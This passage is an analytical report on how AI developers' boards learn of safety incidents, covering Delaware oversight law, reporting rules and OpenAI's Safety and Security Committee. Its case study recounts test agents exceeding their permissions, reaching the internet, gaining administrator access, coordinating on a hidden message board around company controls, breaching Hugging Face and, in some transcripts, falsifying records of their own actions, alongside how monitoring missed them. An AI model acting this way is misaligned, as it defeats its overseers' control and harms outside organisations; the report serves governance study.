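The records also showed that the directors did not hold a call about the first crash for more than three weeks, and that attendance was optional. In February 2019 they decided to put off their own investigation. The D&O Diary's *AI Governance Is a Fiduciary Duty* (2026) calls the 2018 crash an "unmistakable warning", though that is easier to see in hindsight, after the second crash. Boeing's chief executive had assured the directors that the aircraft was safe, and Zurn thought they had accepted this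 too passively.

The stockholders also needed evidence of bad faith. After the second crash, David Calhoun, then the lead director, told reporters that the board had met very quickly after the first and had considered grounding the aircraft. Zurn read the records as contradicting him. If a director describes safety work that the board did not do, a judge can infer that the director knew the board should have done it.

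At this stage a judge must accept a complaint's factual allegations, so Zurn did not find that anyone had acted in bad faith, and no court decided the question. The directors settled for $237.5 million, which their insurers paid (JD Supra, *Boeing's Board Agrees to $237.5 Million*). Boeing also agreed to add a director with safety experience and create an ombudsperson programme for employees' concerns.

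Boeing's board set up an aerospace safety committee in 2019. In January 2024, a panel blew out of a 737 MAX in flight because workers had not reinstalled the bolts that held it. A board can have everything that Boeing's board lacked in 2018 and still not hear about a problem on the factory floor, though one accident does not show that the committee was useless.

### Applying the test to an AI developer

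As of May 2026, no Delaware court had ruled on an oversight claim about AI risk, according to *How Del. Courts Will Likely Evaluate AI Oversight Claims* (Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis, 2026). A court would probably first ask whether model safety is as central to an AI developer as food safety was to Blue Bell.

There is a good case that AI safety is mission-critical for OpenAI and Anthropic. Both depend on their models about as heavily as Blue Bell depended on ice cream, and both have warned publicly that advanced AI could do enormous harm. Mondaq's *Managing Legal Risk in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* predicts that courts will treat AI as mission-critical where it is integral to a company's core products or safety-critical functions. The OpenAI PBC's directors would struggle to argue that safety is peripheral, because they must consider only the mission when they make decisions about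 it.

The strongest argument against extending the duty of oversight is that it has mostly been about obeying the law. Food and aircraft makers work under detailed safety regulations. Directors have much more freedom over ordinary business risks, since stockholders pay them to take some. Stephen Bainbridge, a professor of corporate law, made a similar argument in 2021 against extending the duty to environmental and social risks. If courts applied it to any danger that critics consider serious, judges would second-guess business decisions after every bad outcome.

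The Delaware case on the software company SolarWinds, Construction Industry Laborers Pension Fund v. Bingle (2022), falls between these positions. *The Caremark Rule and Board Level AI Risk Management*, from the Edmond & Lily Safra Center for Ethics, interprets the case as allowing a risk to count as critical even when no binding law addresses it, but only if the company relies on the technology to an extraordinary degree, the risk is ubiquitous, and voluntary standards point to a duty to act. An AI developer seems to meet all three conditions.

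The SolarWinds stockholders still lost. Hackers had used the company's software to get into its customers' systems. A board committee was responsible for cybersecurity, but the full board had not discussed the subject for more than two years. The judge accepted that reporting between the committee and the board was subpar, but held that this was not bad faith. An AI company with a safety committee could probably make the same defence, even if the committee told the other directors very little.

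Vague standards also help directors, because they make it harder to prove that directors knew they were falling short. Akin Gump's *Does AI Care About Caremark?* contrasts AI with accounting, where rules on audit committees give boards a baseline they can meet and feel fairly safe. AI regulation is too fragmented to provide one. A cautious lawyer would respond to this uncertainty by telling the board to do more. Much of the writing that urges boards to act comes from law firms, which sell that advice.

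New legislation has weakened the claim that AI safety is only a business risk. Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. If staff skip a test that the framework requires, the company may now be breaking the law. A board that never tried to find out whether the company was following its framework would look more like Blue Bell's board.

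Stockholders would have trouble winning an oversight claim even over an incident as serious as the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face. If they claimed that OpenAI's directors had no system for learning about risks, the directors could point to the Safety and Security Committee. If they claimed that the directors ignored red flags, they would need evidence that the directors had heard of the earlier escapes and consciously let them continue, and no such evidence is public. OpenAI says that even the leaders responsible for handling incidents had not heard of the agents' message board by early July. If so, the directors were probably at worst careless, and carelessness does not breach the duty of oversight under Delaware law.

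OpenAI's old board might also have trouble meeting this test. If the directors had never required management to report launches and the DSB's decisions, they were relying on management's discretion, as Blue Bell's directors did. A plaintiff's lawyer could cite Toner's testimony that she was used to the board not being well informed. But she and her colleagues were asking questions and eventually fired the chief executive, so it would be hard to argue that they acted in bad faith. OpenAI's parent was a nonprofit without stockholders, so in practice an attorney general would have had to bring the suit.

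AI companies may also face a problem that *Corporate Oversight in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Matera, 2026) discusses for public companies in general. Companies now use AI systems to monitor compliance and detect anomalies and security threats, so boards depend on information that AI helps produce. Oxford Law Blogs adds that companies use AI to filter internal complaints. If a model wrongly discards an alert, no employee has hidden anything, and the directors may not know what the model discards. The law focuses on conscious wrongdoing, so it does not fit such a failure well.

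### How stockholders reconstruct what a board knew

Directors have a legal right to inspect their company's records for any purpose reasonably related to their position. Stockholders have a narrower right under Section 220 of Delaware's corporation law, which is how outsiders usually learn what reached a board. A stockholder sends the company a demand stating a purpose, such as investigating possible mismanagement. If the company refuses, the stockholder can ask the Court of Chancery to order it to comply, but must show some credible basis for its suspicion.

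The stockholder then looks for gaps. If managers discussed a contamination report in March and the board's minutes for March and April do not mention it, the complaint can allege that the directors never heard of it. Jones Day notes that the plaintiff in Marchand built the complaint from such records. After the Boeing decision, Weil Gotshal (2021) advised companies to document their boards' safety oversight in a form they could produce to stockholders. The advice is sensible and probably makes boards discuss safety more often. It also encourages minutes written for a future judge, which may show that a discussion took place but not whether anyone understood the problem.

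Delaware narrowed the right in March 2025. Section 220 now lists the records that a stockholder can normally get, chiefly:

- the company's charter and bylaws
- minutes of board and committee meetings
- materials that the board or a committee received in connection with actions it took
- annual financial statements
- questionnaires about directors' and officers' independence

The list of records that stockholders can inspect does not include emails or chat messages. In the past, courts sometimes ordered companies to hand over emails when the formal records were inadequate. Now a stockholder who wants anything outside the list must show a compelling need for specific records and prove by clear and convincing evidence that they are necessary. If a company has kept no minutes, the court can order it to produce the nearest equivalent.

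Supporters of the change said that demands had become expensive fishing expeditions, which is believable when one company has to produce tens of thousands of documents. Stockholders can still get minutes, so they can still show that a board never discussed safety. But showing that directors ignored a warning may now be harder, because it often requires the warning itself, which at an AI company would probably be in a chat channel, an incident log or an email. Under the new rules, the stockholders in the Boeing case might have struggled to get the emails between directors and the chief executive.

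The wording about board materials may leave another gap. If executives brief the directors on an incident and the directors take no action, the company could refuse to hand over the slides by arguing that they were not connected with any action, even though this is when a stockholder would most want to see them.

Now that Anthropic has sold shares to the public, any stockholder with a proper purpose can demand to inspect its records. OpenAI's stockholders are mostly investors and employees, who may not want a public fight with the company. The public would see little of any records a company handed over, because companies usually insist on confidentiality until a stockholder files a complaint, and then often redact parts of the complaint.

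### Whether AI regulation requires telling the board

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice comes closest to such a requirement. The European Commission published it in July 2025 as a voluntary way for developers to show they comply with the EU's AI Act, and OpenAI and Anthropic signed it. Its safety chapter covers "systemic risks", meaning large-scale harms from the most capable models.

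Companies that sign the Code must make somebody responsible for overseeing how they manage these risks. They can give this job to a committee of the "management body in its supervisory function", which in an American company means the board, or to another suitable independent body. Somebody must also give the overseers assurance that the company's risk processes are adequate. Those with assigned responsibilities must have suitable resources, including access to information.

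The overseers therefore have a fairly good basis for demanding information, and they must receive some assurance about processes. But the Code sets deadlines only for reporting incidents to the EU's AI Office, from two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for some other serious harms, and not for telling the overseers. A company could meet the AI Office's deadlines and tell its board committee at the next quarterly meeting.

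California's SB 53 requires a developer to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The law does not require the developer to tell its directors about the incident, though its published framework must describe its internal governance. A separate rule requires large developers to share staff disclosures with their directors.

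The definition of a critical safety incident is narrow. Most of the categories require death, injury or a catastrophe. The main exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around controls, provided this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Near-misses mostly fall outside the definition. So do process failures, although violating the framework can lead to a penalty of up to $1 million. A developer can therefore break the law by skipping a safety test and not have to report it to the state or to its own board.

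New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, shortens the incident-reporting deadline to 72 hours. Its reports also go to the state, to an office within the Department of Financial Services. Illinois will require outside audits from 2028.

| Rule | Who must hear of a serious incident | Deadline | What the board must receive |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Delaware's duty of oversight | Nobody specified | None | Whatever its own reporting system provides, if it has tried to set one up |
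| EU Code of Practice | The EU's AI Office | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Assurance about risk processes, which may go to another independent body instead |
| California's SB 53 | The Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, with faster notice to an authority if lives are at risk | Staff disclosures, but not incident reports |
| New York's RAISE Act | An office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | No incident reports |

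These laws may still help a board indirectly. To meet a 72-hour deadline, a company needs people who can quickly recognise an incident and decide whether it must be reported, and its lawyers will probably want senior executives to approve the report. By then the company has a short written account of what happened, which it could send to the directors the same day with little extra work. A board can make this a standing instruction even if no law requires it.

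## How an incident is escalated, or filtered out, before it reaches the board

A standing instruction to send directors every incident report works only if someone writes the report, and several people may decide that an event doesn't merit one. AI companies rarely publish accounts of those decisions. The best record comes from OpenAI, which gave dates for several warnings its staff saw before its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026.

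### From the first sighting to the board

Whether anyone notices an event depends largely on where the company has put its monitors. OpenAI had tools that read a model's written reasoning and flag signs of misbehaviour. It ran them on many of its training runs and on most internal use of coding agents, but not on the hacking tests that led to agents breaching Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the monitors OpenAI had in place by late August would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach. OpenAI had been improving its monitoring with hindsight from the incident, so this comparison may make the tools look better than they are.

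Someone then has to classify the event, and the classification determines which team handles it and under which rules. OpenAI wrote in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* that it at first understood the break-in "primarily as a security issue", and security incidents had an established response process. OpenAI's agents had also filled a dormant wiki with posts. SiliconANGLE reported that OpenAI saw this as another instance of misalignment (models behaving in ways their developers did not intend) that it had already described in its research. Staff have little reason to hurry once they have labelled something a known problem. According to Gizmodo, two anonymous people told Reuters that OpenAI had learned about the wiki weeks before Reuters published its story. OpenAI denied a claim that its lawyers had discouraged an investigation.

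Next, the person on call must judge how severe the incident is, often with incomplete information. Stopping a test is certain to waste computing time and annoy colleagues, whereas continuing it may cause no harm.

If the event seems serious enough, a leader hears about it, usually in a summary. The summary leaves out details that looked minor to the responder, even if they would have mattered to a specialist on another team. The leader then decides whether to tell the board. The leader may reasonably want to wait until the facts are clearer or there is a fix to report, but someone embarrassed by the event can give the same reasons for saying nothing.

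### How small losses add up

A board can miss most serious events even when everyone is fairly diligent and nobody hides anything. Suppose staff notice 100 serious events in a year. Four steps remain: classifying the event, judging its severity, telling a leader and telling the board. If each step passes on 80% of the events that reach it, 80 get through the first step, 64 the second, about 51 the third and about 41 the last.

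If a second route, such as a staff hotline to a director, independently caught half of all serious events, it would pick up about half of the 59% that management's route loses and raise the total to about 70%. Management's route could match that alone only if each of its four steps passed on about 92% of the events it received. Making one step perfect, without the second route, would raise the total to just 51%.

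The weak point in this calculation is its assumption that the two routes are independent. If an auditor works from management's list of incidents, or hotline reports go to the same security chief, the second route will tend to miss the same events as the first. With the greatest possible overlap, the board would hear of only 50% of incidents. The chance of reaching the board probably also varies between incidents, since any board would hear of a fire in a data centre. The calculation leaves out incidents that nobody noticed.

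Near-misses are much less likely to reach the board. If each step passed on only half of them, the board would hear of about 6%. The 50% rate is again hypothetical, but there are good reasons to expect a low one. At every step somebody asks what harm the event did, and the answer is none. Often somebody has already fixed the immediate fault, so a report seems like a formality. People also get used to near-misses that keep happening, which makes them even less likely to pass them on.

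Reporting laws do little to push near-misses upwards. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* points out that a disused wiki full of agents' posts does not fit neatly into any category that triggers a report under the EU's code. A company can choose a wider definition, such as the one in Wei and Heim (2025), *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, which counts events that "did or could have caused harm" as incidents. Staff who used that definition would have less excuse to discard a near-miss when they classify it, though they could still then rate it as trivial.

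### OpenAI's warnings before the break-in

The team that spotted an agent on Artifactory's improvised message board around 26 May also saw agents reaching the internet when they were not allowed to. OpenAI has not said which team this was, whether the team filed a report, or whom it told.

The security alert of 27 June reported suspicious scanning inside the research network. Responders traced it to a run of ExploitGym, a test of how well models can exploit software flaws. OpenAI says they also found that agents were using Artifactory as a message board and to move around the network. So the on-call staff had diagnosed much of the problem correctly when they advised that the run did not need to stop.

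Their reasons for that advice are not public. Mowshowitz (2026) complains in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* that the company's technical report contains essentially none of its employees' reasoning. One plausible explanation is that the staff took the alert as a sign that the test was working, since a hacking test is supposed to produce activity that looks like hacking. They may also not have known that agents had gained administrator access to Artifactory the day before.

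Responders found evidence of that access on 5 July, after heavy agent activity had knocked Artifactory offline. This time they opened a security incident, but OpenAI says the message board and its significance "were not apparent" to the leaders in charge of the response.

That is the clearest loss of information in the record, because responders had identified the message board eight days earlier. OpenAI's wording leaves open whether nobody told the leaders or somebody told them in a way that did not register. The leaders therefore dealt quickly with a compromised piece of software, but not with a group of agents that had learned to work together around the company's controls and would probably find another way to do so after a repair.

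On 6 July OpenAI told JFrog, the company that makes Artifactory, about the flaw the agents had used. The hacking tests restarted the next day, and OpenAI has not said who approved the restart.

The agents then broke into Hugging Face, and OpenAI did not find out for about a week. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, concludes that the company's monitoring failed to alert even the researchers running the test. On 17 July, the day after Hugging Face announced that it had been attacked, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether its own data was safe.

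A new alert arrived at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, and responders began to stop the tests about five and a half hours later. In the meantime the agents had got deep into OpenAI's own systems and read 956 stored secrets. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that these included credentials belonging to the company's security monitoring tool. On 20 July OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files. Hugging Face confirmed it had already replaced two of the credentials while responding to its own break-in, and the two companies realised they were probably investigating the same event.

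| Date | What staff had found | What the company did | Who is on record as knowing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| About 26 May | An agent on the message board, and forbidden internet access | Not public | One internal team |
| 27 June | Scanning by agents that shared a message board | Let the test continue | On-call responders |
| 5 July | Agents with administrator access to Artifactory | Took it offline, repaired it and resumed tests on 7 July | Response leaders, who missed the significance of the message board; JFrog from 6 July |
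| 19–20 July | Agents inside OpenAI's systems, and a link to Hugging Face | Stopped the tests | Executives and Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI's models were behind the break-in | Told the public | Everyone, including the SSC |

OpenAI escalated quickly once it knew that it had harmed another company, disclosing the incident publicly about a day after making the connection. It had almost eight weeks to escalate the earlier warnings, but there is no public evidence that any of them reached anyone above the people who handled incidents.

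OpenAI's blog post on the incident is more self-critical than the technical report the company published the same day. The post says that the early signals "should have", not just "could have", triggered an earlier response, and that weaknesses in how the company escalated early warnings were a contributing cause.

### When the Safety and Security Committee heard

In its first public statement, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) wrote that it was regularly briefing the SSC about the strict new controls on its research systems and their impact, which included slower research. OpenAI has since updated that page, but SecurityBrief Asia reported the line about the briefings at the time, so it was not added later. By 24 July, a spokesperson had told Fortune (2026) that the SSC was overseeing the company's review. On 28 July, OpenAI added that it would go through the completed review with the SSC and with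 the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), its internal group of safety leaders.

The committee therefore knew about the break-in by 21 July at the latest. Public information doesn't show whether it had heard anything before 20 July, when it was first briefed, or whether anyone told it at that briefing about the warnings from May and June. The word "regularly" is slightly odd in a statement made one day after OpenAI had linked its models to Hugging Face. The briefings may have started earlier, over the trouble with Artifactory, or "regularly" may have described a plan for future briefings.

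According to the technical report, the teams working on the response reported regularly to "executive leadership". The report mentions the SSC only at the end, as one of the bodies involved in reviewing the investigation and the fixes.

Not For Private Gain (2026), a group that tracks whether OpenAI keeps the promises it made to state attorneys general, has asked the company to disclose how it kept the SSC informed as these events came to light and what the committee did in response. The request seems modest, because OpenAI has already published the time of an alert to the minute and could presumably also publish the date a committee chair was notified.

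OpenAI's silence is weak evidence that the committee knew nothing, since companies rarely disclose what they tell their directors. A briefing in early July might have changed little, because even the response leaders apparently did not have the May and June observations in a usable form.

### What outside investigators could check

OpenAI let two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research work on its premises for a total of six days. In METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they count roughly 1,200 agents on the main message board, with more than 70,000 messages and files between them in under a week.

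No human could have read that much as it happened. Even afterwards, the investigators had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. In about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, an agent had falsified part of the record of its own actions. The falsifications they found were small tests and easy to spot. Still, a company that relies on such transcripts to learn what its models did now has to check whether they are true, and its board is several steps further removed from the transcripts.

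We cannot tell from the investigation where the warnings got lost. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) lists the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards and internal investigation as out of scope. Almost all its data came from 7 to 13 July, after the missed warnings. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the published version, although METR says the company removed nothing important to METR's conclusions except where the report notes otherwise. The account of who knew what inside OpenAI therefore comes almost entirely from OpenAI.

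### Incidents in California's complaint

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI recently admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. It also alleges that the company refused to give details of all the incidents it knows about. According to the state, OpenAI answered subpoenas with public material, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders.

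OpenAI has publicly disclosed far fewer than 80 cases. It published six in September, and the total was 19 by mid-October, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*. The gap does not prove concealment, because no court has tested the allegations and "lost control" could cover anything from an agent that looked up a forbidden web page to the attack on Hugging Face. Many of the 80 may be near-misses that the company found only when it searched old records.

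OpenAI did not dispute the number in its reply. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) quotes a spokesperson who pointed to the technical report, the independent investigation, the notices to affected organisations and a new framework for disclosing misalignment. The spokesperson said that the lawsuit appeared to single out OpenAI over a problem "identified by every major AI lab". This has some merit, since Anthropic and Meta have also reported that their models hacked real systems during tests, but it does not provide the list the state asked for.

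OpenAI was able to count the incidents for a state investigator, so it could do the same for the SSC. It is not public whether the committee had the figure before the attorney general did.

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government did not hear about it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". The California complaint seems to refer to the same breach when it mentions attacks on foreign government databases that hold sensitive health information.

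How to prevent another such delay depends on what caused this one. If OpenAI discovered the breach only in late summer, while searching its logs, the fault lay mainly in monitoring, and no rule about telling the board would have helped in June. If staff knew earlier, either they were slow to report it to leadership or the company was slow to notify the victim. In both cases, a board that hears of incidents only when the company notifies a victim would not have heard until September.

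### OpenAI's new escalation rules

OpenAI has since begun to rewrite its procedures. Its technical report describes a set of severity-based triggers for escalation, which was still under development in August. The behaviours it covers include:

- attempts by a model to get around the boundaries of its environment
- unauthorised coordination between agents, or between separate runs
- getting past another company's security controls

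The plan will set a response for each level of severity and specify which teams must take part and who may pause a run, isolate a system or approve a restart. For the most severe alerts, responders should now pause the activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes of being paged that the alert is false. If this rule had applied on 27 June and OpenAI had rated the alert among the most severe, the test would probably have stopped, because the alert was genuine.

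None of the triggers in the technical report lists the board or the SSC as a recipient. The alerts go to researchers and security engineers, and the plan focuses on involving the right specialists, which was the most urgent fix. OpenAI may have unpublished internal rules about telling directors, but under the published plan, whichever leader receives the incident report still decides whether to tell the board.

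In September OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, which sets out how it will track, investigate and disclose cases of misalignment. The same announcement included a new process for reporting safety issues internally, according to *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026). Public disclosures also inform directors, though they are an awkward way for a committee to learn of incidents at its own company.

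### Deciding what a board should hear

The best argument against sending more to the board is that directors would be overwhelmed. Spending ten minutes on each of 80 incidents would take a committee more than 13 hours, and those 80 are presumably a small fraction of all alerts. The volume is also growing. OpenAI now monitors all internal uses of its models that involve tools, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*. The SSC's members are part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that they have dedicated staff. Directors who get a hundred reports a month will skim them and could miss a serious one, and management could still truthfully say that it told the board.

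This is a good argument against forwarding everything, and a weaker one against forwarding a few things automatically. A board can write down in advance a short list of events that it must always hear about within a day, however harmless they look. For an AI developer, the list might include:

- a model reaching the internet or an outside system without permission
- a model gaining administrator access to the company's own systems
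- a restart of any test that staff stopped because containment failed
- a required safety check that staff skipped or finished late

With these triggers, the SSC would have been due notices around 26 May, on 5 July and on 7 July, all before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems. Good triggers are easy to write with hindsight, and the next serious incident may not match any of these. The first notice would also have depended on the team in May knowing about the rule. Even so, three short notices in six weeks would not have been too many to read.

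Triggers work best when they describe facts. Staff can argue that an event was too moderate to count as "a severe misalignment incident", but they have little room to dispute "a model reached the internet without permission". A factual trigger also shortens the route, because the responder who confirms the event can write directly to the committee's chair, with a copy to the chief executive, and nobody has to judge its severity or decide whether the board would want to know. In the hypothetical calculation, cutting the four steps to two raises the share of incidents that reach the board from 41% to 64%.

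Everything below the triggers can go into a regular summary with counts by type and severity. The Decoder reports that METR wants AI companies to log these incidents systematically and to investigate the most serious ones in depth, ideally with independent researchers. Such a log would make the summary easy to produce. The counts can also reveal problems that a single near-miss would not. For example, forty cases in a month of an agent leaving a note in a software store would suggest that the company's isolation does not work.

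Counts can mislead, however. A company that doubles its monitoring will probably find more incidents even if its models behave no worse, and directors who react badly to a rising number will discourage managers from finding incidents. The summary should therefore include how much activity the monitors covered. It should also use the same definitions each quarter, or at least note when they changed.

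Management still decides which cases count as minor, and a committee can check those ratings by reading a random sample of the cases. Suppose a company files 400 minor cases in a quarter and 20 of them were actually serious. A sample of 30 would have about an 80% chance of including at least one of the 20. If only four were serious, the chance would fall to about 27%. Sampling is thus a decent way to catch a habit of playing down incidents, but it would probably miss a single buried one. Someone other than the managers who rated the cases has to draw the sample, and whoever reads it needs enough technical skill to disagree with the ratings.

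More reporting also creates some legal risk for directors, since a warning they received can later support a claim that they ignored it. A cautious lawyer might prefer that the board keep few records of warnings, but having no reporting system is also risky under Delaware's duty of oversight. A fixed list of triggers seems a fair compromise, since directors would receive few enough warnings to show how they responded to each.

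The committee should also approve any change to the list. Otherwise managers could raise the reporting threshold after a month of embarrassing incidents, and the directors would see only that the reports had stopped.

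## OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee and its rights to information

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) could probably adopt a list of triggers like this at any time. It can demand almost any report from management and stop a release if the report worries it. But the main public sources on its rights, OpenAI's memorandum with California and its two safety frameworks, contain very little about what management must send the committee unprompted, and no rule about incidents.

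### How the committee became independent

The SSC's original members included OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. OpenAI (2024) announced the committee in May 2024, the month Toner publicly complained about how little the old board knew. Altman and three other directors, Bret Taylor (chair), Adam D'Angelo and Nicole Seligman, led it. It was to make recommendations to the full board, starting with a 90-day review of the company's safety practices. Paul Nakasone, a retired general, joined in June. Carrier Management (2024) also listed the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and the head of security, Matt Knight, as members.

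At least three of the committee's members were reviewing work they did or managed themselves. This made the committee a weak check on management, though it had one small advantage, which was that directors could ask the head of security about a problem directly. An independent committee lacks that access, so it needs formal rights to information.

The Safety and Security Committee (SSC) became independent in September 2024, after the 90-day review. According to OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024), it became a board oversight committee under Zico Kolter, responsible for critical safety and security measures in the development and release of models. OpenAI said that executives would brief the committee on the safety evaluations for major releases. The Verge (2024) reported that Altman was no longer a member. The day before the announcement, the nonprofit's board had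 adopted a written resolution on the committee's authority, formally a "Unanimous Written Consent". The committee still gets its authority from this resolution, which OpenAI has not published.

In the final version of the October 2025 restructuring, which the attorneys general of California and Delaware accepted, a committee of OpenAI's charity oversees safety at the business. OpenAI's original proposal could have left the committee with much less to oversee. It called for a typical public benefit corporation and a separate charity devoted to philanthropy, with no explicit connection to AI safety, according to Not For Private Gain's first assessment of the deal, in November 2025.

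### What the California memorandum grants

The memorandum that California's attorney general signed with OpenAI is the most detailed public source on the SSC's rights. Delaware's attorney general issued a statement that covers most of the same points.

Clause 9 keeps the SSC inside the charity, with the authority it received in 2024. That authority includes "overseeing and reviewing the safety and security processes and practices" of the charity and the companies it controls. The charity and the business must also sign a contract that gives the committee "an effective approval right" over the business's actions on safety and security.

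A right to approve indirectly gives the committee a right to information, because management has to explain what it wants to do before it can act. With only a veto, the committee would have to find out about a plan itself, and management could go ahead unless somebody objected. Clause 9 suggests that the committee has a right to approve, but the value of that right depends on which actions it covers. It surely covers the launch of a major model. It is much less clear whether management needs approval to restart a hacking test, as OpenAI did on 7 July 2026. If it does, somebody should have asked the committee first. The contract may specify which actions need approval, but OpenAI only has to give a copy to the attorney general and doesn't have to publish it.

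Clause 10 comes closest to a rule about what the committee must receive, though it applies only to the chair. Kolter may attend every meeting of the business's board and of that board's committees. Clause 16 requires the business to have an audit and risk committee, where an incident might well come up first, and Kolter could sit in on that too. He must also receive:

- all information that the business's board regularly gets
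- any additional information it gets about the safety and security of AI

The chair's right to information is broad, but it covers only what management has already told the business's directors. An observer with the same right in 2022 would have learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter, as the board did.

The wording might also not cover a one-off document that isn't obviously about safety, such as a memo in which an executive accuses the chief executive of dishonesty. Part of the memo Sutskever sent to OpenAI's outside directors in 2023 concerned a safety review, so a chair in Kolter's position would have had a good argument for seeing it, but he would still have needed someone to tell him it existed.

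Kolter is independent because he is not a director of the business, but this also means he probably can't use a director's legal right to inspect its records. Clause 10 is only a partial substitute. Committee members who sit on both boards have the stronger right, but they also have divided loyalties.

Clause 11 contains the SSC's best-known power, to require safety measures up to halting a release. The clause does not help the committee learn of a reason to use that power. It does make the committee harder to weaken without notice, because the charity must tell the attorney general in advance about any material change to the committee's authority.

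Clause 13 may be the most useful of these clauses for a committee that wants to investigate. The business must give the charity, free of charge, the staff and resources it reasonably needs for its mission. The clause mentions employees, advanced research and AI models, and Delaware News also lists access to employees among the Delaware terms. If the two sides disagree about what is reasonable, the charity's board decides. On paper, the charity could ask for an engineer to pull the logs of a failed test and for a copy of the model to experiment on, and the business could not simply refuse.

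The right belongs to the charity as a whole, however, and clause 13 doesn't mention the SSC. *OpenAI Report Card*, an advocacy site, overstates the right when it describes the memorandum as requiring the charity to staff and resource the committee properly. The business can also insist on arrangements that protect the value of its research. An engineer on loan to the committee would presumably return to the managers whose logs he or she had been reading, which would make it harder to be blunt.

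Clause 18 gives the attorney general's office its own meetings with OpenAI. Members of the charity's Mission & Strategy Committee must be available twice a year, and senior people from the business every quarter, or more often if needed. The SSC has no role in these meetings. OpenAI must also ensure that the office gets "timely information about its operations", though the memorandum, oddly, has no such timeliness requirement for the SSC's chair. The office still alleged in its November 2026 lawsuit that OpenAI was withholding details of incidents.

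### No deadline and no list of reportable events

The memorandum doesn't set a deadline for telling the SSC about an incident or define which events management must report. Suppose AI agents escape from a test on a Monday and engineers repair the fault by Wednesday. The business's board next meets five weeks later, and its papers contain one line about a resolved infrastructure problem. Kolter receives that line at the same time as the other directors. OpenAI has then complied with clause 10, even though nobody on the committee knows that the agents escaped.

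The memorandum is much stricter about corporate transactions. Clause 19 requires the charity to give the attorney general at least 21 days' written notice before it consents to a change of control of the business. Under clause 20, the notice must include all material facts, and an incomplete notice doesn't count as filed. If the memorandum had a similar provision for incidents, a one-line summary like the one above would not satisfy the rule.

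The omission is reasonable, because the attorneys general were reviewing a charity's restructuring, and detailed rules about AI incidents might have gone out of date within months. The rules may also exist in a document the public can't see, such as the 2024 resolution or the contract on approvals. The gaps in the memorandum therefore don't prove that management is free to withhold incidents from the committee, but if it withheld one, the public would have no clear rule to cite.

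The memorandum gives an observer's seat on the business's board only to the committee's chair. This mattered little at first, because every other director of the OpenAI Foundation also sat on that board and received its papers. It matters more now that the committee has a second member, Paul Christiano, who is not on the board. The Foundation sensibly made him an observer when it appointed him, but the memorandum doesn't require this, so OpenAI could presumably take the seat away without breaking its agreement with California.

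The charity could fix some of this without the state's help. Under clause 7, the business can't amend its "Corporate Governance Guidelines" without the charity's written approval. If the two boards put an incident-reporting rule in those guidelines, management could not later drop it on its own.

### What OpenAI's safety frameworks add

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is the company's policy on AI capabilities that could cause severe harm, defined as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI wrote it for its old corporate structure, but it gives the SSC a stronger right to demand information than anything in the memorandum. The committee can review decisions and "require reports and information from OpenAI Leadership" as needed for the board's oversight role. The board can also reverse decisions.

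This would have helped the directors in 2022. Toner found out for herself that the Deployment Safety Board had approved one enhancement to GPT-4, not three. The Safety Advisory Group (SAG) is the rough successor to that body. Under the framework, OpenAI must document the reports the SAG receives, its decisions and its reasoning. An SSC member who doubts management's account of a safety review can now ask for those records.

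The framework is weaker on what the committee gets without asking. It gives the SSC "visibility into processes", which could mean anything from live test results to an annual presentation. Management appoints the SAG's members and chair, and can reject the group's advice or decide without it. The framework doesn't require anyone to tell the SSC when management does either, though these are probably the decisions a safety committee would most want to know about.

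The procedure for emergencies also leaves out the SSC. If a severe risk develops quickly, the SAG can review it on a fast track, and its chair should coordinate with management on an immediate response. The framework also commits OpenAI to investigating employees' reports of violations of the framework, but not to sharing those reports with the committee. In practice, a competent executive would surely phone Kolter about a severe, fast-moving risk, so the greater worry is an event that looks moderate at the time.

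In May 2026 OpenAI added a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet its obligations under California's SB 53 and the EU's code of practice. Its section on critical safety incidents refers to an internal "AI Safety Incident Response Plan", which covers how staff detect an event, decide whether it counts as an AI safety incident, rate its severity and notify "appropriate internal teams". The company then decides whether it has to report the incident to the authorities. The framework doesn't mention the SSC in describing this process, though the response plan itself may well include the committee.

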